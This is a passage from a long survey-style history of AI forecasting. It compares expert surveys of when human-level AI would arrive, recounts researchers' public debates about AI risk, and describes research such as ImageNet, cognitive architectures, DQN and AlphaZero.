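Leaving out respondents from the general AI conferences removes about half of the gap between Müller and Bostrom's survey and the 2016 survey. Müller and Bostrom's other three groups had medians between 2048 and 2050, and the 2016 survey had no group committed to building general AI. Part of the remaining gap probably comes from Müller and Bostrom's fixed-probability questions, which tend to produce earlier dates.

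The definition also became stricter, from "most human professions" to every task. Grace's team pointed out in their 2017 paper that this alone should make their date later than earlier ones. The evidence conflicts on how much later. In Gruetzemacher's survey, the dates for 99 percent of tasks were much later than those for 90 percent. But Zhang and colleagues found almost no difference between the dates for their 90 percent threshold and those for the "every task" wording of 2016. Gruetzemacher's respondents saw all the thresholds in one questionnaire, in ascending order, which made it obvious that 99 percent was harder than 90. Most people in the other surveys saw only one definition of HLMI, and may have given much the same date for any phrase that suggested human-level AI. If so, the stricter wording explains only a few of the 21 years.

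Zhang's team asked 49 of the 2016 respondents the same question again in 2019, which is the best check on whether researchers changed their minds. The year by which these respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving moved from 2062 to 2076, or from 46 years away to 57.

With so few people, the change was not statistically significant. The group was also not typical of the 2016 respondents. Only 14 percent of those who answered again had studied in Asia, compared with 29 percent of those who did not answer again, which may be why the group's dates were somewhat late in both years. The result is too weak to show that researchers became more pessimistic, but it does not support the idea that they were predicting earlier dates.

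The other evidence from 2016 to 2022 is mixed. AI Impacts' first report on the 2022 survey described the timeline as eight years shorter than in 2016, because HLMI had gone from 45 years away to 37. But six years had passed between the surveys, so the forecast date was only two years earlier. Over the same period, the year for a 10 percent chance of HLMI became later, moving from 2025 to 2029, and the year for a 50 percent chance of full automation of labor moved from 2136 to 2164. Zhang's respondents in 2019, however, gave earlier dates for several nearer-term milestones. They expected an AI to write a *New York Times* bestseller by 2034, when the 2016 answers had implied 2059. The team suggests that recent advances in language processing may explain this. Researchers could evidently become more optimistic about a particular task without changing their view of when machines would do everything.

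### What changed between 2022 and 2023

The thirteen-year shift is much harder to attribute to the method. Grace and colleagues used the same definition and nearly identical questions in both years. They widened the sample from two publication venues to six, but people from the four new venues held similar opinions to people from the original two. Among people who answered in the fixed-probability format, the change was statistically significant (*p* = 0.0001). The fixed-year format produces later dates, but its 2023 result of 34 years was still shorter than the 2022 result of 37 years from both formats combined. The date for a 50% chance of full automation of labor also moved 48 years earlier, to 2116.

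Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the year for a 10 percent chance of HLMI on AI Impacts' list moved from 2029 to 2027, and the year for a 90 percent chance from 2288 to 2186. Measured from the year of each survey, the wait fell from 7 years to 4 for a 10 percent chance, from 37 to 24 for a 50 percent chance, and from 266 to 163 for a 90 percent chance, a drop of 35 to 43 percent in each case. Optimists have the most influence on the 10 percent figure and sceptics on the 90 percent figure, so people with very different views all seem to have shortened their timelines. The 2023 estimate is more precise because more people answered, but individual forecasts remained widely spread.

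The 2022 survey closed in early August, about four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By the next survey, in October 2023, researchers had seen a year of rapid progress, two widely publicised open letters about the dangers of AI, and governments starting to discuss regulation. The 2023 survey cannot separate the effect of the technology from that of the attention it received.

Respondents changed their forecasts for specific tasks much less. Of the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, 21 had earlier forecasts and 11 had later ones, and the average change was one year. This is partly because respondents already expected most of the tasks within about ten years, so those dates could not move thirteen years earlier, as the HLMI date did. But it may also mean that the new HLMI date reflected a general feeling that AI was advancing faster, more than a fresh look at what machines still had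 to learn.

### Surveys since 2023

No later survey of AI authors has yet extended this series. Grace ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 she still described the results as "coming soon". In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report from early 2026, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues treat the 2023 survey as the most recent large one. In a smaller 2024 survey of AI researchers, cited in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), 63 percent expected AGI within 20 years. The middle respondent therefore expected it by 2044 at the latest, which is not far from 2047. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a newer survey, in which more than half of the AI researchers wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems. People with quite different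 timelines could share that opinion about policy.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, started a panel in 2025 that answers new questions every month. Its members include AI scientists, economists, people from industry and policy research, and "superforecasters", who have done unusually well in forecasting tournaments. The Institute also surveys the public. For one of the first questions, panelists considered scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. The Institute's *Introducing LEAP* reports that the experts' figure for the rapid scenario was 23 percent. The Institute first presented this as a probability, then corrected itself after critics pointed out that the question had asked what share of the panel would choose that scenario. Someone certain that 23 percent of panelists would choose it would give the same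 answer as someone who saw a 23 percent chance that all of them would.

In April and May 2026 the Institute asked panelists for an AGI date. Its definition requires a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in the job. Running the system may cost up to five times as much as human labour. This definition is easier to meet than HLMI in most respects, because HLMI includes physical work, covers every task and has to be cheaper than people. It is harder in one respect, because the system has to outperform very good professionals, not just workers in general. The panelists were also forecasting when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which might be some time after the first such system appears.

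The median expert saw an 80 percent chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave it an 80 percent chance, and their median year was 2047.

The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, so it is not quite equivalent to the 50% years in the earlier surveys. Given an 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100, an overall chance of 50% corresponds to 62.5% among the cases where it does (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). That is halfway between the experts' 50% and 75% marks, so their overall 50% year would be around 2057. This conversion is rough because it combines medians from separate questions.

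A mostly easier milestone got a later date than HLMI did in 2023, which is odd after three more years of fast progress. One possible reason is that the respondents changed, since the panel includes economists and policy researchers as well as people who build AI. Another is the wording. Either could explain the later date without anyone having lengthened their timeline, and the panel's own answers suggest that opinion was moving the other way. The Forecasting Research Institute asked twice, nine months apart, how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a scale where 8 stands for a technology as important as electricity. The average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts who answered both times, and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. The Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges that panelists have also tended to underestimate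 near-term progress on AI benchmarks.

People who work at a leading AI company expect much faster progress. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) surveyed adults in the United States and staff at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Ninety-one percent of the staff and 39 percent of the public expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Baum's respondents in 2009 gave even odds of Nobel-level research by 2045, although making one discovery is a lower bar than doing such research in general. Over half of the Anthropic staff also expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by 2030, compared with 5 percent of American workers. In Walsh's 2017 survey, by contrast, non-experts expected human-level machines sooner than experts did.

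## What leading researchers said in public

Surveys collected guesses from hundreds of anonymous researchers, but rarely their reasons. Well-known researchers explained their views in interviews, articles and talks, many of them after 2014, when Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about the danger from machines far more capable than people. Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates voiced alarm around the same time. *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) pointed out that none of the three was an AI researcher, then quoted some researchers who were unworried. *AI Researchers On AI Risk* responded with a list of researchers who were worried. Such lists show that the field was divided, but they include little about what the researchers disagreed on.

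### Far off, and a distraction

In February 2015, Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, said in Splinter's *The case against killer robots* that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". He said Mars might be overcrowded in a few hundred years, but nobody could do anything useful about it now. Evil machines might come too, "maybe hundreds of years from now, maybe thousands of years from now".

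Ng pointed out that translation programs had processed nearly all the text that exists in both English and Chinese, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that people must learn in a very different way, and that human-level AI would need new algorithms and ideas. In *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, Ng added that almost all the economic value of deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) came from examples that people had labelled with the right answer, which are in limited supply. He hoped for a breakthrough in learning from unlabelled data, but said nobody could predict when one would come. This weakens his estimate of "hundreds of years", because an unpredictable breakthrough might also come soon.

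Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook, held a milder version of this view. A commenter in *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, a forum thread about "unfriendly AI", summarised a video in which LeCun said that human-level AI was not near but would raise important issues when it was. He said that until then people should discuss the risk but not act on it, partly because the public already overestimated it.

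Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, argued that people who feared AI were confusing intelligence with autonomy, since a machine could be very capable without having any aims of its own. He also argued that success on narrow tasks did not carry over to broad ones. He told Carmichael (2016), in *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition*, that the programs that won at *Jeopardy!* and the board game Go were "narrow, highly engineered systems", and that nobody knew how to turn them into general ones. His institute had offered $50,000 for a program that could pass the multiple-choice part of a science exam for 13-year-olds, and no entrant scored above 60 percent.

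The closest thing to an official statement of this position was *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, published in September 2016 by Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence. Its seventeen-member panel, chaired by the computer scientist Peter Stone, found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". The panel wrote that nobody had built a machine with lasting goals of its own, and that nobody was likely to in the near future. Existing systems were tailored to particular tasks, and each new application took years of specialised research. The panel also worried that public fear might drive AI development underground, which would hinder work on making it safe.

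The organisers had asked the panel about life in a typical North American city up to 2030, so the finding covers about fifteen years. The panel went further in one sentence, calling a race of superhuman robots probably not "even possible", but it gave no argument for this and did not estimate when general AI might arrive. The panel's judgement was not independent of the other sceptics' statements, because Etzioni and Rodney Brooks were both members.

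Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the leading AI textbook, agreed with the panel that there was no imminent threat. But in comments to gotcha! for *Artificial intelligence wants to be your bro, not your foe*, he rejected what he took to be the panel's implication that there was no long-term risk either.

### Possibly within decades, and worth preparing for

Some of the people who expected general AI soonest were trying to build it. Shane Legg, who had proposed the term AGI, co-founded the London company DeepMind in 2010. In a 2011 interview with Alexander Kruel, he gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2018 and a 50% chance by 2028, and called AI the greatest risk of the century. Legg's co-founder Demis Hassabis made an AI ethics board a condition of selling DeepMind to Google. Hassabis described the technology as neutral in itself and said people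 had to make sure they used it responsibly.

When OpenAI's founders announced their laboratory in December 2015, they wrote that AI's surprising history made it hard to predict when human-level AI might come within reach, and they gave no date. They wanted a leading research institution to exist when that happened, one that would put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests. Their argument for preparing would have been much the same whether they expected human-level AI in ten years or fifty.

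Bostrom's argument did not rely on an early date either. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell quote his statement that it was "no part of the argument in this book" that a big breakthrough was close. He even thought the experts in his own survey had given too little probability to late dates. He and Russell worried that people would specify a machine's objective badly and that the machine would pursue it more cleverly than they could. Such a machine would not have to be conscious or malevolent. Ng's assurance that software would not "turn evil" therefore addressed a popular fear but left Russell's concern largely unanswered.

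### Etzioni's poll and the reply

Etzioni thought that news coverage of Bostrom's book had misled people about what experts believed, so in March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent an anonymous poll on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, and 80 replied. The fellows are mostly researchers with at least ten years of significant work behind them.

AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019) reproduces the only question. It began with Bostrom's definition of superintelligence: an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" at almost everything, from scientific invention to wisdom and dealing with people. Then it asked: "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" The fellows seem to have picked one of four answers:

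| Answer | Share | Number of fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

In an MIT Technology Review article that September, Etzioni combined the last two rows and concluded that 92.5 percent of the fellows considered superintelligence "beyond the foreseeable horizon". The headline was that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity.

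Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, and Russell replied in the same magazine. They mainly objected that Etzioni had not asked whether AI was a threat, whereas Müller and Bostrom had. More than half of the most-cited AI researchers who answered that earlier survey saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. Dafoe and Russell also denied that the two sets of dates conflicted. More than half of Bostrom's respondents had put even human-level AI more than 25 years away, so most people would naturally say the same of superintelligence. Russell, one of the fellows Etzioni polled, had given that answer himself and was surprised to find it used as evidence that he saw no danger.

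Dafoe and Russell were right that "more than 25 years" does not support the headline. In Etzioni's 2016 poll, the phrase covered every date after 2041. A fellow who expected superintelligence in 2045 would have chosen the same answer as one who commented, according to BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence*, "Centuries most likely. But not never." Etzioni also asked for one answer instead of probabilities. Someone who agreed with the combined forecast of Grace's 2016 survey would probably have answered "more than 25 years", even though that forecast gave a one-in-ten chance of human-level AI within nine years.

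The poll does support the narrower conclusion that very few senior researchers expected superintelligence within 25 years. That was a fair correction to newspaper reports that it was close.

Dafoe and Russell overreached in places too. They suggested that Etzioni's headline could just as well have been that 75 percent of experts thought superintelligent AI inevitable, but expecting something to happen one day is weaker than thinking it inevitable. Their own figure on danger came from only 29 of the 100 most-cited researchers. They also recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine" in September 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that an eminent expert can be badly wrong about his own field, but not how often this happens, because nobody collects the cases in which a dismissive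 expert was right.

Etzioni responded on 2 November. He apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, repeated that claims about AI risk should rest on data, and said that the White House report on AI had eased his worry about media coverage. He did not defend his reading of "more than 25 years". In his interview with Carmichael, he had already said that malevolent AI was "a reasonable thing to think about" on a scale of 50 or 100 years, which is closer to Russell's position than the headline was.

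### When it will come, and when to start work

Etzioni's article treated a distant date as a reason not to worry. But people who agreed about when general AI would arrive often disagreed about whether it was too early to work on its risks. In the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), two advocates of safety research wrote that they expected high-level machine intelligence later than AI scientists tended to. They wanted research to begin anyway, because they thought making such machines safe would take several decades of research and coordination. LeCun also thought human-level AI was not near, but he concluded that it was too early to work on its risks.

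In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Russell argues that if a problem is forty years away, starting now gains little if the solution takes five years, but waiting is a mistake if it takes forty. He also responds to Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars, pointing out that nobody was trying to overpopulate Mars, while billions of dollars were going into the attempt to build general AI. He suggests that a closer parallel would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe when they got there.

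Ng also said that he did not know how to work on the problem productively, which was a better argument than the one about how far off general AI was. Nobody in 2015 knew how a generally intelligent machine would work, and safety methods designed for the wrong kind of machine might be useless. Whenever general AI arrives, the strength of this objection depends on whether researchers can find problems that are worth solving on present-day systems and will still matter on later ones. Advocates of early work thought they could, and published lists of such problems.

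Etzioni later offered another reason to wait. He expected achievements such as fully self-driving cars and AI doctors to serve as warnings, like canaries in a coal mine. Once these arrived, he thought, people would still have ample time to design off-switches and decide what AI must never do. This argument doesn't require a forecast date, but it assumes that the safety work can be finished between the warnings and the arrival of general AI, and he had no more evidence about the length of that period than anyone else had about the date.

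Ng thought that fear of killer AI was leading policymakers to spend resources on "a phantom" while they neglected job losses. That is a reasonable worry about the attention of governments, but a much weaker objection to a few dozen academics studying the problem. Some of those who called the risk remote did not object to this research.

### Martin Ford's interviews

Martin Ford interviewed 23 prominent people in AI between February and August 2018 for his book *Architects of Intelligence* (Ford 2018), including Bostrom, Russell, Hassabis, Ng, LeCun, Etzioni and Brooks. He asked each of them for the year by which human-level AI would have a 50 percent chance of existing. Five declined to answer, and 16 of the 18 who gave a year did so only on condition that Ford not attach their names to their answers.

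The two researchers who spoke on the record gave the earliest and latest dates for general AI. Ray Kurzweil said 2029 and Rodney Brooks said 2200. When the news site Axios compared the two forecasts in *A look at the surprisingly quarrelsome field of artificial intelligence* (2018), Brooks called Kurzweil's "nonsense" and said that machines would be about as clever as a mouse by 2029. Brooks later wished he had answered 2300, the year he was using in his talks.

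Four of the 18 answers fell between 2029 and 2040, and the other 14 fell between 2068 and 2200. The mean was 2099. Brooks wondered whether his answer had raised the mean, and it had, by about six years. The median was 2093, so one or two outliers do not explain the late mean.

Ford's result is more than thirty years later than the 2016 survey's 2061, even though he asked for a year at a fixed probability, the format that usually produces earlier dates. He had only 18 respondents, and their fame does not make them better forecasters. He also gave them no exact definition of human-level AI, and discussing unsolved problems for an hour beforehand may have made it seem further away. Because some researchers were reluctant to answer in public, the dates that newspapers could attribute to someone by name came mostly from people with unusually firm opinions, so readers saw 2029 and 2200 far more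 often than the years in between.

Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, a pioneer of deep learning, told Ford, "It's useless to guess a date because we have no clue," and said only that general AI would not arrive in the next few years. Borrowing an image from LeCun, he compared researchers to climbers who near the top of a hill and see more hills behind it, without knowing how many. He listed an understanding of cause and effect among the things still missing.

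Bengio also said he had badly misjudged progress over much shorter periods. In 2014 his group built a program that wrote captions for photographs. A year earlier, he would have said that this could not be done within a year. He had not expected the advances in machine translation or the Go program AlphaGo either. People remember surprising successes better than breakthroughs that failed to arrive, so these examples are weak evidence that researchers were generally too pessimistic. But they are a good reason to distrust confident statements about what could not happen in the next few decades.

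Geoffrey Hinton, another of the pioneers, told Ford that a machine might hold a convincing two-hour conversation in 10 to 100 years, with only a very small chance before the end of the next decade. He expected reasoning to be one of the last things that neural networks did well. Neither he nor Bengio was worried about superintelligence. Hinton considered nuclear war and an engineered virus much bigger threats. Bengio called the scenarios "science fiction", though he thought it fine for some people to study them and acknowledged that things might look different in a few decades.

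### Who changed their minds in 2023

In early May 2023, Hinton announced that he had left Google, partly because of his age and partly because he had changed his mind about how digital intelligence compares with human intelligence. Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers* quotes his old estimate for machines smarter than people: "I thought it was 30 to 50 years or even longer away." On Twitter that month, he gave a new estimate of 5 to 20 years, without much confidence.

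Hinton changed his view because of GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI had released in March. He estimated that models of this kind had between 500 billion and a trillion connections, far fewer than a human brain, yet GPT-4 held hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person. He inferred that it might have a "much better learning algorithm" than people do (Fortune, 2023). This is almost the reverse of Ng's 2015 argument from translation, though Ng compared how much data each learner needed, while Hinton compared how much knowledge each stored per connection. Hinton also pointed out that GPT-4 could learn new things quickly. It could do so only after training on far more text than anyone could read, so Ng's observation about data was still true, but it had become a weaker reason to expect general AI to take a long time.

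Hinton also argued that many copies of one model can run on different machines and that all of them can know whatever one learns, while people have to teach each other slowly (Brown, *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*). He had made much of this argument to Ford in 2018, when he said that one person cannot hand over the strengths of the connections in their brain to another, and that advanced AI would need many systems sharing what they learned. The new element for him in 2023 was the performance of language models, which he saw starting to reason with common sense. He had expected reasoning to come late.

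By April 2025, Geoffrey Hinton's range was 4 to 19 years, with a good chance of 10 or less. That meant 2029–2044, barely different from the 2028–2043 he had estimated in May 2023. PPC Land presents the April 2025 range as a significant acceleration, but it is comparing it with an interview from March 2023.

Bengio changed his position in the same year. In written testimony to the US Senate in July 2023, he said that ChatGPT and similar systems had surprised him and many others. He had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, and now believed it could come within a few years or decades. He also began to argue for much more work on the risks, as *Do people seriously worry about existential risk from AI?* notes. In May 2023, he and Hinton signed a statement that called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority. The thirteen-year shift in the 2023 survey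 of AI authors suggests that many of their colleagues had moved in the same direction.

LeCun, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, was not persuaded. Fast Company Middle East listed him first among experts who thought the fears were overblown, under a heading that called AI "dumber than a dog". *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that he put the chance of an AI catastrophe at effectively zero. But in October 2024 he wrote that human-level AI would take several years, if not a decade. That falls within Hinton's range, so by then the two men disagreed far more about how dangerous AI was than about when it would reach human level.

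## Research programmes for general capability, 2010 to 2018

Most AI researchers in the 2010s worked on particular tasks, whatever they believed about when general AI would arrive. Müller and Bostrom described general AI as "merely a long-term guiding idea" for most research. The few researchers who pursued it directly agreed that task-specific work left something out, but they disagreed about what.

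### One task, one score

Researchers usually relied on benchmarks, which are large sets of problems with known answers. Different groups built competing systems, ran them on the same problems and compared scores.

The best-known example is the ImageNet challenge, a yearly contest in recognising objects in photographs that ran from 2010 to 2017. As Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, the organisers gave every team the same training photographs, more than a million, each labelled with one of 1,000 categories. The teams' programs then labelled new photographs whose correct labels the organisers kept secret. A program could make five guesses per photograph, because a photograph could show several objects, such as a dog and a sofa, but had only one official label. Its error rate was the share of photographs for which all five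 guesses were wrong.

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a deep neural network, now called AlexNet, in the ImageNet image-recognition competition. In the official results, its error rate was 16.4 percent, or 15.3 percent with extra training data, compared with 26.2 percent for the next-best team. AlexNet learned from the raw pixels, while most of the other teams described each photograph with hand-designed formulas for shape, texture and colour, then trained a fairly simple classifier on those descriptions. AlexNet had 60 million adjustable numbers, and the team trained it for about a week on two graphics processors.

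The runner-up's 26.2 percent was no better than the previous year's winning score of 25.8. The organisers had changed some of the categories, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but the older approach seems to have stalled. Because everyone had taken the same test, rivals could not put AlexNet's lead down to easier photographs. According to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019), nobody had entered a deep network in 2010 or 2011, and by 2014 nearly all the entries were deep networks. The winning error kept falling, as figures from Russakovsky's team and *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) show:

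| Year | Winning error rate |
|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% |
| 2011 | 25.8% |
| 2012 (AlexNet) | 16.4% |
| 2013 | 11.7% |
| 2014 | 6.7% |
| 2015 | 3.57% |
| 2017 | 2.25% |

A trained person got 5.1 percent wrong on a sample of 1,500 photographs from the dataset. In *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), a Microsoft team reported an error rate of 4.94 percent, which it believed was the first published result to beat that figure. The team cautioned that this did not make machine vision better than human vision in general. Many human errors came from not knowing the differences between similar categories, such as the dataset's 120 kinds of dog, or from not realising that a category was an option.

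The score also did not measure whether a network could learn a new category from one photograph, or whether it had learned what a letter opener is for. The contest treated even closely related skills as separate tasks. In 2013 it had three: naming an object, naming and locating one, and finding every object in the picture. Only one of the 24 teams entered all three.

### Cognitive architectures

Many people at the annual AGI conferences thought general AI still needed a design for the whole mind. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) defines a cognitive architecture as the overall structure of an intelligent entity. In practice, it is a program that combines memory, reasoning, learning and choice of action, and uses the same mechanisms for every task.

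Soar, led by John Laird at the University of Michigan, is one of the oldest cognitive architectures. It keeps a description of the current situation in a working memory. If-then rules that match the situation suggest possible actions and rank them, and Soar carries out the best one. When the rules do not settle the choice, Soar sets a new goal of resolving it, for instance by working out what each action would lead to. It then stores the answer as a new rule so that it does not have to solve the same problem again. ACT-R, led by John Anderson at Carnegie Mellon University, also uses if-then rules, but its main purpose is to model how people think, including how long they take and what mistakes they make. Ben Goertzel's OpenCog combines several kinds of reasoning and learning around one shared store of knowledge.

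An architecture like Soar can work on any task once somebody has supplied the starting knowledge. That is a real kind of breadth, but supplying the knowledge takes a lot of human work, as adapting Watson did. These projects also had no shared test like the ImageNet benchmark. The 2012 AGI conference in Oxford and a companion meeting on AI's risks drew only 111 people in total.

### One learning algorithm for 49 games

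DeepMind's founders wanted a learning algorithm that nobody would have to redesign for each new task. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. The company tested its program, the deep Q-network (DQN), on games for the Atari 2600, a home console popular in the 1980s. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) described a first version and reported results on seven games. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, published by Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues in *Nature* in February 2015, described the full version and reported results on 49 games.

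DQN converted each colour frame of the game screen to a grey image of 84 by 84 pixels and passed the last four images to a neural network, because a single image does not show which way a ball is moving. The network had one output for each of the 4 to 18 actions a game allowed. DQN also received changes in the score and the number of lives left. It had no built-in information about what the actions did or what the objects on the screen were.

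Each output is a prediction, called a Q-value, of how much reward will follow if the program takes that action now and plays as well as possible afterwards. Training adjusts the network to make this quantity small:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'; \theta^-) - Q(s, a; \theta)\right)^2\right]$$

- $s$ is the situation (the last four images), $a$ is the action taken, and $s'$ is the situation that follows.
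- $r$ is the reward. DeepMind counted any gain in score as at most 1 and any loss as at most −1, so that the same settings would suit every game.
- $Q(s, a; \theta)$ is the network's prediction, and $\theta$ stands for its adjustable weights.
- $\max_{a'} Q(s', a'; \theta^-)$ is the highest prediction for any action $a'$ in the next situation, according to an older copy of the network with weights $\theta^-$.
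- $\gamma$, set at 0.99, makes later rewards count for less.
- $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over stored experiences.

Suppose that in Pong, the table-tennis game, the network predicts 0.50 for moving the paddle up. The score does not change, and the older copy's best prediction for the next situation is 0.70. The target is 0 + 0.99 × 0.70 = 0.693. The prediction was 0.193 too low, so training changes the weights slightly to raise it. Over many such corrections, the value of winning a point spreads backwards from the moment of scoring to the moves that led to it.

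To keep learning stable, DQN stored its last million experiences and trained on random batches of 32, because consecutive frames are too similar to learn from in order. It also used an older copy of the network to keep the training targets fixed for 10,000 steps at a time, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015). To find new strategies, DQN acted at random, at first for every action and later for one in ten.

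Mnih's team reports training on 50 million frames per game, or about 38 days of play. Van Hasselt and colleagues give the total as 200 million frames, which comes to 38.6 days at 60 frames per second. The 50 million "frames" must therefore be decisions, each covering four frames of the game.

#### The results against a human tester

DeepMind compared DQN with a professional games tester, who practised each game for about two hours. DQN therefore had over 450 times as much practice. The tester and the program both played without sound, for up to five minutes at a time. The comparison puts random play at 0 percent and the tester's average at 100 percent. These are some of the scores that van Hasselt and colleagues list:

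| Game | Random play | Human tester | DQN | DQN relative to tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video Pinball | 16,257 | 17,298 | 42,684 | 2,539% |
| Boxing | 0.1 | 4.3 | 71.8 | 1,708% |
| Breakout | 1.7 | 31.8 | 401.2 | 1,327% |
| Pong | −20.7 | 9.3 | 18.9 | 132% |
| Enduro | 0 | 309.6 | 301.8 | 97% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 15,693 | 2,311 | 13% |
| Frostbite | 65 | 4,335 | 328 | 6% |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 4,367 | 0 | 0% |

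DQN beat the human tester on 23 of the 49 games. On 29, it scored above 75 percent of the human score, the level the paper counts as broadly comparable. Its median was 93.5 percent. The mean, 241 percent, is less informative because a few games dominate it. In Video Pinball, for example, the tester barely outscored random play, so DQN's percentage is enormous.

The failures follow partly from the learning rule, which gave less weight to later rewards. DQN made 15 decisions a second, so a reward 30 seconds away was 450 decisions away and counted for about 1 percent of its value. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to complete a long series of moves before scoring. Random play scored nothing, so DQN had almost no chance of finding a reward to learn from.

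In a harder test, each game started from a position that a human expert had reached and ran for up to 30 minutes. DQN's median fell to 47.5 percent. Some of its success in the first test may therefore have come from familiar openings, although the longer playing time could also have affected the result.

#### A general method and a general system

DeepMind trained a separate network for each of 49 games, and *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on one game could not play another well. One method therefore produced 49 narrow systems. A general method can produce a good system for each of many tasks, whereas a general system is a single trained system that can do many tasks itself.

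DeepMind announced the result in *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015), which called DQN a "general purpose learning agent". That is a fair description of the learning procedure, but none of the trained networks was general. Shane Legg co-wrote the DQN paper, which cites his and Hutter's definition of intelligence when it states its aim. That definition covers learning from scratch, so it should be applied to the whole procedure, starting with an untrained network. By that measure, DQN was far more general than Deep Blue.

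A program that played both Pong and Breakout would have needed two networks and a way to choose between them. Both games involve hitting a ball with a paddle, so a child who has played one has a head start on the other, but the second network would have learned nothing from the first.

### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

DeepMind's next successes used increasingly general methods, but each trained system still played only one game. In March 2016 its program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. AlphaGo combined a search through possible moves with neural networks trained first on records of human games and then on games the program played against itself. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games. Later that year AlphaZero used nearly the same procedure for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), and beat the strongest programs in all three.

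Oren Etzioni objected in 2016 that nobody knew how to turn a highly engineered Go program into a general one. AlphaZero partly met this objection, since its method involved much less game-specific engineering and could be applied to chess with few changes. But DeepMind still trained a separate network for each game. The method was also more limited than DQN's in that it needed the exact rules to simulate moves, whereas DQN had to discover what its actions did.

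Agent57, which DeepMind introduced in 2020, had the same limit. It beat a standard human score on all 57 games in a larger Atari set, but MIT Technology Review pointed out that it had to retrain for each game, just as AlphaZero could learn chess, Go and shogi but not all at once.

### Concepts that people bring to a task

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman argued that systems such as DQN started with too little prior knowledge. Their test case was Frostbite, one of the Atari games DQN played worst. The player jumps between moving ice floes to collect blocks for an igloo, while avoiding animals and the water. A person new to the game already knows that objects keep existing and usually move smoothly, and that animals may chase things, whereas DQN had to learn everything from the pixels and the score.

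Lake and his co-authors wanted machines to understand physical objects and other agents' goals early on. They left open whether engineers should build this knowledge in or the machine should learn it before anything else. The machine would use it to form causal models, combine parts of old concepts into new ones, and get better at learning over time.

"Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People" also proposed testing systems by changing a game's goal. Someone who can play the Atari game Frostbite can immediately try to get the lowest possible score, or to beat a friend by as little as possible. DeepMind's DQN could do neither without more training, because its Q-values predict reward under the old goal. Changing the goal is a better test of generality than another high score, since it requires a system to use what it knows for a new purpose.

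Lake's earlier program gave the approach some support. It treated a handwritten character as a sequence of pen strokes, and after seeing one example of an unfamiliar character it could recognise others about as accurately as people did. But the researchers supplied the idea of a pen stroke, which does not help in playing Frostbite. If people have to choose the right concepts for every new field, the method is less general than it looks. In a 2019 essay, Richard Sutton argued more broadly against building in human knowledge.

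### Lessons in order of difficulty

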